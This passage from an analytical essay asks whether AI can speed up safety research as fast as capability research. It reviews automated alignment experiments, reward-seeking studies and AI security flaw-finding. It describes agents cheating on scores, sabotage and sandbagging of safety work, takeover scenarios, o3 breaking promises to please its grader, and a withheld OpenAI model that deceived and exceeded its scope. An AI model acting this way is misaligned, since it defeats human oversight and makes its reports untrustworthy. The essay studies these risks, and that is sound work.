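Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks with clear goals and answers that are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. Anthropic sets the goal and scoring method of its training-speed test in advance, and OpenAI defines its research intern by its ability to do "well-defined" tasks. The speed-up could be much smaller for research that depends on judgement, which includes much safety research.

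Nobody has published a figure for safety research comparable to METR's 1.9, because there is no agreed score for how safe a model is. The closest substitute is a model's score on tests of its behaviour, such as Anthropic's automated audits. These scores have improved from one model to the next, but they become less reliable as models learn to recognise the tests. In a November 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reports that AI investigators compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

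Even the resources that go into safety research are hard to see from outside. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

Even without a figure for safety research, we can work out how fast it has to go. The bottleneck example starts with a lead of one generation. If capability research now runs 1.9 times as fast and safety research has not sped up, that lead lasts about 13 months. It lasts more than three years at METR's lower figure of 1.3, and six months at its upper figure of 3. To keep the lead, safety research has to speed up by as much as capability research has, and by more if each new generation is harder to make safe than the last.

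## How far AI speeds up safety work

No figure exists for how much AI speeds up safety research, but AI systems have now done safety work in experiments where people scored the results. Their performance depended mostly on how easy the work was to check. AI agents beat human ideas within hours where good tests already existed, but the best model did little better than guessing where people had to judge which research was worth doing.

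### Three kinds of alignment work

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates three kinds of work that people tend to discuss together:

- **Empirical alignment research** means designing and running experiments once there is some agreed idea of what to aim for. An example is finding out which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark, a standard test of its behaviour.
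- **Conceptual alignment research** means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. It relies on theory and judgement.
- **Direct alignment work** means making one particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, where empirical research is science. Examples include checking a model's training data and supervising the model while it trains.

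He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although empirical researchers do it today and often find it the hardest part of their work. An AI that can raise the score on any given benchmark may still be unable to judge which scores are worth raising.

Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate empirical alignment research at about the same time as capability research, because the two need nearly the same skills. An agent that can design an experiment, write the code and raise a capability score can do the same with an alignment score. He therefore sees little reason to hurry this kind of automation. He would rather people worked on good measures for the agents to aim at, which he expects them to lack.

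Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a verifiable signal of progress to train on. Automating it would also bring the largest benefit. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do it well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, since the same AI could then prepare the other two kinds of work for automation. Direct alignment work might in principle make a system entirely safe, but without better concepts people would find it hard to be sure, and they would have to recheck whether their methods still worked for each new generation of AI.

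### Ten failures that already have tests

The most thorough test of automated empirical research comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known kinds of misbehaviour that already had public benchmarks and asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce them.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
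|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
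| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

These faults were in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each fault, four agents first surveyed existing research. Five researcher agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

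In each cycle, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and chose one. It had to write a short paper describing the method before it saw any results, so it could not make up a justification afterwards. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of a stronger model or had a larger model generate the training data. Another monitor rejected the method if the code did not match the paper. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring.

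The evaluator measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, so an agent could not score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 15% of the gaps scores 30%, and one that closes 60%, 60% and 0% scores 0%.

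The evaluator also tested each trained model on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, because a model can become safer by becoming less useful. It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses, but a method that causes a modest loss could still pass.

Scores rose on all ten failures. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

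The most convincing check was Petri, an automated audit in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its results slightly overstate how well the chosen methods work. They did not use Petri to make that choice, and the chosen methods still did better on it than the untrained models on almost every failure. Using a variety of benchmarks was essential, because the improvement did not carry over when agents optimised for only one.

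The methods reduced the failures without removing them. In extra runs on sycophancy, for example, the full setup closed between 23% and 29% of the gap. The score fell by about six points without the forum where agents shared their results, and by almost nine without the survey of earlier research. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each of these comparisons rests on a single run, so they are only suggestive.

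The agents also tended to have the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the existing literature, which favours those approaches. Scores still rose, and agents switched approach when another worked better. But if the favoured approach had a hidden flaw, nearly all of the proposals would have shared it, the kind of correlated error that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

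*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's blog, makes a broader claim than the paper on the same work, whose title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because every result depends on people having already described the failure and built several tests for it.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran an earlier study in the same programme. Anthropic summarised it in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to train a stronger one. This is closer to the long-term problem of people having to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. Experimenters can score the results here too, because they know the right answers to the questions they set. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that automated researchers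 are prone to cheating. In their own experiment, they caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

### The agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but they had to come up with the concept themselves. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures.

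The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips they trained on. One researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

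This does not show that the agents have better ideas than people, because the researchers had one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

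A different experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence about the value of human direction. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. So on these tasks, a person's suggestion about where to start did little to help an agent that could read the literature and try many things.

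The agents did not need much judgement because each attempt took half an hour on one chip. This will not hold for every failure. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and may need many long runs to measure. In that case, they expect alignment progress to continue but fall behind capability progress, where feedback is easier to get. If five agents each tested 30 of 150 methods, one at a time, and every test took three days, the search would take 90 days instead of two. More chips would help, but each agent would still have to wait three days to learn from its last attempt.

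One remedy, which would make judgement important again, is to have a model predict whether each method will work, then reserve the long experiments for the best candidates.

### Making particular models safer

AI already does some direct alignment work, such as reading models' reasoning for signs of cheating, but people decide what it looks for. Chen and colleagues went further and had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with a result close to that of the released version. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples, from simple templates and public datasets. Meta, by contrast, used over 1.4 million human comparisons between answers to align its Llama 2 chat models.

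The experiment comes closest so far to the safety loop, since one model improved the alignment of a slightly stronger one. But it was an easy case. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 against 158), and the early Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also optimised directly for the Petri score that Chen and colleagues then reported, so there was no separate test like the one for the small models. They did reject solutions that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests, which ruled out two easy ways to raise the score without improving the model.

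*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a similar process in rounds. In each round, several automated methods attack the current model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. ReSI collects the attacks that worked, tries out combinations of training methods and data on a small scale, and trains the most promising combinations in full. A new version qualifies to replace the current one only if it is safer, follows instructions about as well, and does not refuse many more harmless requests. The qualifying version with the largest safety gain is attacked in the next round. The process stops when no version qualifies or after a set number of rounds.

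The limits on lost ability are measured against the original model rather than the previous round's model, which prevents small losses from adding up. If a model could lose 2% of its score in each round compared with the round before, it could lose about 18% over ten rounds without ever failing the check.

Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models, then tested them with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns and that the training had not included. The attack's average success rate fell from 86% before ReSI to 31% afterwards, when the four models ranged from 17% to 43%. Among the leading commercial models they tested, the lowest rate was 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

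This is a large improvement against an unfamiliar attack, although the attack still succeeded almost a third of the time. The comparison with the commercial models also slightly favors ReSI, because its four models had just been trained to resist this kind of attack.

Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive, but only in a limited sense, because the search procedure and the tests stay the same and only the model under repair changes. The repaired model does not take over the research in the next round. Unlike Carlsmith's safety loop, ReSI therefore has nothing that makes the tenth round more productive than the first. It does show that a company could repair every new version of a model this way with little human effort, as long as the tests remain good.

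Cotton-Barratt describes a danger in relying on tests in this way. People may become better at designing training that makes a model aligned than at measuring whether it is aligned, and choosing whatever scores highest could then give a worse model than following their best guess about how to train it. He also imagines a very different future for direct work, in which a model that already cares somewhat about being aligned reflects on its own training and steers itself further in that direction. Nobody has done this deliberately. It would put the AI's full ability behind the effort, but people would first have to be confident that the model was aligned enough at the start.

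### Choosing what to work on

Agents with a score to raise can make up for poor judgement by trying many things. But in most research, people have to choose between proposals before anyone has run them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety by showing them pairs of research proposals and recording how often they preferred the one that experienced safety researchers preferred.

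The researchers often disagreed at first, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

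Random guessing would score 50%, so the model closed about a third of the gap between guessing and human performance. Even that is uncertain with only 92 pairs. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on that many, and Fable 5 is at the top of that range.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model with unusual but correct opinions would score badly. The experts also disagree with the label almost a quarter of the time, even on the pairs people felt most strongly about. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong complained that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals were all for empirical research, so the benchmark does not cover conceptual questions, such as what alignment should mean, where experts probably agree less.

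Training can improve a model's judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a method that takes records of agents working on long tasks, finds points where the agent could have gone in two directions, and labels the better one by what eventually happened. A model trained on these choices then advised another agent on new tasks, which were not safety research, and that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%.

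So AI's judgement improves when it has many decisions with known outcomes to learn from. Safety researchers could collect such records for empirical work, for instance by having agents carry out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results. But they can't do this for the most important question, whether a method will keep a much stronger model safe, because they can't observe the outcome until that model exists.

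There is also no agreed way to tell when an AI is ready to do safety research alone. Alignment researchers told Transformer in May 2026 that they knew of no public test for this and no consensus on what would be good enough.

### Flaws that nobody has time to fix

Computer security is an example of AI speeding up the discovery of problems and little else. Carlsmith lists finding and fixing security holes among the ways AI could make the world safer, and finding them has become much easier. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

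In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each program. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to 2 November:

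| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People had reviewed about 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those they received. Fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. It calls human review the limiting step in the process.

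The backlog of possible flaws awaiting review is growing. By early October, Anthropic had found just over 29,000 and reviewed about 6,000. By early November, it had found almost 9,000 more but reviewed only a few hundred more. Even allowing for rounding, the models found more than ten possible flaws that month for each one that people checked.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is more critical of the same programme. It counts 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, the public list behind the dashboard. Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since September but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 of the ledger's 7,349 entries remained after duplicates and withdrawn findings were removed. Of these,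 Anthropic had reported 4,866 that were still not marked as fixed and was preparing to report another 193.

The two counts of repairs measure different things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found that the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and advertises its products at the end of the review. Either count is a small fraction of the flaws reported, though Anthropic is right that patches will lag behind reports because they take time.

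The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own, so Garrity is probably wrong to take the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The rise is still a bad sign, because the models had reported the same flaws more than once, and Anthropic noticed only after counting many of the repeats as separate reports to maintainers.

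The quality of the reports depends heavily on whether a person has checked them. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix, and it excludes findings that nobody reviewed. In November, cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported on 34 of the 45 flaws Anthropic had sent him. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision. Overstated severity adds to the work. Cornelißen repeats an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

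In October, Anthropic responded to the backlog by letting maintainers ask for scans and sort through the findings themselves. By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner this way, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic's paid partners would otherwise do, and many of them are volunteers. cURL has stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it receives so many from all sources.

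Checking flaws before reporting them gives a higher rate of repair but a much lower volume. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that tests and documents every flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, or about 96, compared with 629 for Anthropic. The figure is Cornelißen's own account of his own product, but it suggests that maintainers are willing to fix flaws when someone else has done the checking.

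The unfixed flaws have done little visible harm so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. But attackers can use similar models to find the unfixed flaws, and they don't need a maintainer's approval to exploit them.

Companies that align their own models have an easier task than Anthropic's security team because they control the whole process. When Sonnet 5 found a better way to train Opus 4.8, Anthropic could adopt it without persuading the maintainers of 680 projects. But someone still has to decide whether a method is safe to use in a real product, and AI agents can propose methods much faster than people can examine them. The half-hour experiments have already produced 1,601 short papers on ten problems. If automated researchers start finding dangers that nobody has described before, each finding will need the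 kind of checking that the security firms do, with less certainty about what counts as a real flaw.

### Which parts of the loop are turning

For known failures with good tests, AI can now find a safety method, apply it and confirm that the score improved. The method often works on larger models too. But nobody has shown this safety loop running twice in a row. Chen and colleagues, for example, did not use the improved Opus 4.8 to align its successor.

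Chen and colleagues acknowledge that building the tests is still mostly human work, and that it must be redone for each generation because more capable models find the old tests too easy. They suggest training a model on what people knew before each earlier generation came out, so that it can predict the next generation's new failures. They also suggest automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that a model would find hard to recognise as a test. Both would automate some of the work that Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual. Until something like this works, the range of failures that AI can reduce will grow only as fast as people can describe and measure new ones.

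If AI makes the parts of safety research it can do ten times faster, then by the bottleneck formula it must do about 53% of the work for safety research to match a 1.9-fold speed-up in capability research, and 74% for it to match a threefold speed-up.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how safety researchers spend their time, so it is hard to say how close AI is to these figures. Writing code, running experiments and reading transcripts may make up half the work, which would make the lower figure plausible. To reach the higher figure, AI would probably also have to take over much of the test design, checking and choice of projects. TASTE suggests that AI isn't ready to choose projects.

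## Whether stronger models can be trusted with safety work

Stronger models may learn to choose research projects well, but developers can use that skill only if they have safe access to it. Carlsmith considers two objections on this point fundamental. An AI that wants power might sabotage safety research, and an AI capable enough to transform safety research might also be capable enough to take over. Even an AI that doesn't want power could do poor safety work if training had taught it to care mainly about its score.

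### Sabotage aimed at safety research

Carlsmith calls the first problem "differential sabotage". An AI that secretly wants power has reason to work hard at making AI more capable and to do bad work on anything that could expose or change its goals. The capability loop would continue at full speed while the safety loop relied on bad results. Bowkis and colleagues worry about honest errors, which occur wherever research is hard to check, but a saboteur would choose the places where an error does the most damage.

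A model doing safety research could plant errors in its work, or it could hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging is harder to catch because a reviewer has no mistake to find and can only suspect that the model could have done better.

The possibility of sabotage also weakens one of the arguments for automating alignment research. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies must learn to evaluate AI's work in biology and other sciences too. But a scheming AI could do honest biology and dishonest alignment research, so success in biology would be poor evidence about alignment research. Developers would need stricter checks, because a check that catches nearly all honest mistakes may miss sabotage designed to get past it.

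There are two reasons to doubt that sabotage would succeed: the AI may not scheme at all, and if it does, each act of sabotage risks exposing it. Suppose people notice each act with a probability of 10%. If the AI spoils 50 experiments, the chance that they notice at least one is 99.5%, but if it spoils only three, the chance is 27%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a few well-placed errors could ruin a safety case. A false assumption shared by many papers might be enough. Even when people find an error, they may not recognise it as sabotage, since subtle sabotage looks just like a mistake.

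Developers can also compare a model's performance on capability research and on empirical alignment research, which need nearly the same skills, as Cotton-Barratt argued. They should be suspicious of a model that is excellent at raising capability scores but oddly poor at raising alignment scores. This comparison works much less well for conceptual research, where nobody knows what level of performance to expect.

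A scheming AI might not want capability to advance quickly. Carlsmith notes that an AI that seized control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself, since it too would want its successors to share its goals. It might therefore help people by slowing down capability research, or it might do good alignment research and keep the results from them. If it expects its successors to share its goals anyway, perhaps because the company trains them the same way, it has no reason to hold capability back.

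### Whether useful AI arrives before dangerous AI

Carlsmith's other objection concerns "dangerous rogue options", meaning ways an AI could disempower humanity that have a real chance of working. An AI that does top-level safety research can write code, run large experiments and work out how to change other AI systems. Those skills would also help it escape control, and it would need wide access to a company's computers to do the research. Critics conclude that developers must make a lot of progress on alignment before they can use such an AI safely.

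Let H be the capability level at which AI can radically improve the security factors, and D the level at which it could disempower humanity despite people's precautions. The sweet spot is the range of levels x where

H ≤ x < D.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take over could also do top-level alignment research. If so, H is no higher than D, but the two could still be almost equal, which would leave no usable sweet spot. In a footnote crediting Cotton-Barratt, Carlsmith adds that D could even be lower than H, for example if an AI were brilliant at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at research.

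Better computer security raises D, and better ways of getting good work out of AI lower H. Both levels may also differ by use. For example, AI might be able to help rivals negotiate a slowdown well before it can do excellent alignment research, in which case there could be a sweet spot for coordination but none for alignment.

Results from today's models make it likely that AI can be somewhat useful for safety work before it is dangerous. In August 2026, agents that were nowhere near able to take over the world reduced ten alignment failures. But people had already described and measured those failures, so the agents' work was far from a radical improvement in safety, and it doesn't show where H lies.

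Even if the sweet spot exists, it might not last long. Suppose it spans two years of progress at the pace before 2025. Frontier models would pass through it in about 13 months at METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace, and in four and a half months at the 5.3 times in the bottleneck example. The sweet spot also probably comes late, when models are already doing much of the research and progress is faster. In the step example, the first two steps take nine months, while the fourth and fifth together take little more than one month.

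Developers could slow down to make this period last longer, but they would have to know that they were in it. Carlsmith lists the possibility that they won't know as a separate worry. To find D, developers have to estimate what an AI could do if it tried to take over, and a sandbagging AI would make their estimate too low.

In the levels above D, which Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", developers can still use AI for safety work, but they rely on the AI choosing not to take over. He doubts that limiting what AI is able to do will be enough all the way to superintelligence, so he expects anyone who builds one will have to enter this zone. The danger rises gradually within the zone. If an AI has many ways to take over, its scruples have to rule out every one of them, and if success is nearly certain, even a weak desire for power might be enough to make it try. Using the AI safely then depends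 mostly on what training has taught it to want.

### AI that wants a high score

Scheming is only one way an AI's motives can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming.

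Some reward-seekers would want the grader's approval for its own sake. Others would want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals, which makes them close to schemers. The two kinds behave alike as long as someone is grading them. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which extends the idea to a wider family of motives, reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis about what training produces because the goal is simple. The model doesn't have to work out that scoring well now would serve some distant aim.

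A fitness-seeking AI has no particular reason to harm safety research, but it would still harm it more than capability research. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the main near-term danger is that such systems try to do well only in ways that people can check. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 20 of every 100 tasks, and graders catch 95% of shortcuts in capability work but only 60% in safety work. One bad result would get through in capability research and eight in safety research. The gap would grow as the model learned which shortcuts succeed and took more of them.

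Better grading is a remedy for score-seeking but not for scheming, because a pure score-seeker would do excellent safety research if people could reliably reward it, while a schemer would keep looking for a moment when nobody was watching. However, Redwood Research warns that score-seeking motives are unstable and could turn into coordinated, long-term misalignment after deployment, for instance as copies of a model influence one another through shared context. In that case, a test on release day may be a poor guide to the same model's behavior months later.

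### Teaching a model what its grader wants

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users, because they usually want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers about a world in which the grader preferred one thing and users or company leaders preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The gap between the copies,

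(rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other side prefers it),

measures how far the model sides with the grader.

They put the information in training documents because a model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test. They needed two opposed preferences because models tended to assume that everyone agreed. In an early attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style.

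To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Most of the tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided more with the grader, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

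In a higher-stakes test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

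Changing the belief about what the grader wanted roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking its promise, and multiplied the late copy's odds by almost 70. The late copy had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished made little difference. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest. Its behaviour was easy to improve, which is encouraging, but the improvement depended on what it thought would earn a high score.

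Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests also made it more responsive to graders, raising the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86.

These results do not describe the models that people use, because companies add safety training before release. They also cover only coding environments, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations. But Højmark and colleagues expect safety training to help less than it appears to. A reward-seeker that behaves badly on a test may learn only that this test rewards good behaviour. It would then score better on alignment tests without becoming more trustworthy where nobody grades it.

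Reading a model's written reasoning will not always reveal the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### Why such traits spread

Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average level of a trait. The change depends on the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and in reinforcement learning reward takes the place of reproductive success. For a trait that a share p of the model's answers have, the covariance is

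p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

If the trait adds 0.2 to the average reward, the covariance is about 0.002 when 1% of answers have the trait and 0.05 when half do, so the trait spreads about 25 times faster in the second case. A developer who tests for it early might find almost no sign of it and be surprised by how common it soon becomes.

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause high reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave each possible answer of a small language model a fixed yes-or-no trait and varied how closely the trait correlated with the quality that earned reward. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, traits that correlated negatively became less common, and the Price equation predicted the curves very well. A trait that none of the answers had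 could not spread, however useful it would have been.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms.

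Diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind gets reinforced in 1% of the training. Asking "what will the grader check?" helps with all of them, so it can get reinforced throughout. In the toy model, sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more diversity this takes.

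A good automated safety researcher has to handle many unfamiliar tasks, and varied training is an obvious way to prepare one for that. If the toy model's result holds for frontier models, the same training would make the researcher more likely to try to please the grader. Developers could weaken the effect by making sure that pleasing the grader and doing good work earn the same reward, but for fuzzy tasks they often can't.

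### Evidence that points the other way

The o3 result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had much less of this reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning makes a model a reward-seeker.

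Reinforcement learning can also teach good behaviour that carries over to new situations. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models then scored higher on a broad range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open OpenAI model, using their own training data. The trained model was also better at resisting prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad character. The gains on other models were much smaller, which they attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

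Anthropic's audits also gave newer Claude models better scores through 2025. Better scores cannot rule out reward-seeking if reward-seeking models do well on alignment tests, as Højmark and colleagues expect. They are still good evidence that cruder failures, which would also undermine safety research, have become rarer.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a stronger model that had become worse on some measures of alignment. The release had been planned for October, but OpenAI cancelled it because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also did more than people had asked without checking back for instructions.

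OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But the new model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its own actions, according to Jain's account in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Both behaviours matter a great deal for automated research. A safety researcher who can't rely on an agent's report of what it did has to repeat the work or examine every step.

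Optimists can fairly point out that the tests found the problem and that OpenAI cancelled a release because of it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Pessimists can point out that alignment did not improve along with capability, and that the tests caught a model misbehaving in ways they were designed to detect, whereas a scheming model would try to pass them. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where both loops run. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

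### From score-seeking to takeover

Paul Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take over, and score-seeking might be one way this could happen. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that decides its reward.

The strongest reply is that gaming a grader is much less serious than taking over. The late copy of o3 broke a promise in order to finish a coding task, which required no long-term plan or cooperation with other copies. Barak also saw no very significant scheming or collusion in current models. People catch much of the cheating, and each failure they catch gives them a chance to improve the next model. Perhaps score-seeking will continue to cause problems, but better grading will keep it under control.

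This is a good reply about today's models but weaker as a forecast. Redwood Research fears that score-seeking motives could turn into longer-term ones, which would make takeover more likely. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning and models learn more about their own situation. At METR's estimate of the current pace, the next three years would bring almost six years of progress at the old pace, so evidence about today's models could go out of date quickly.

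## How much effort and time safety work gets

Trustworthy AI helps safety research only if developers use it for that research and allow time for the work to finish. Companies make these choices while competing with one another and publish little about them.

### What developers give to safety

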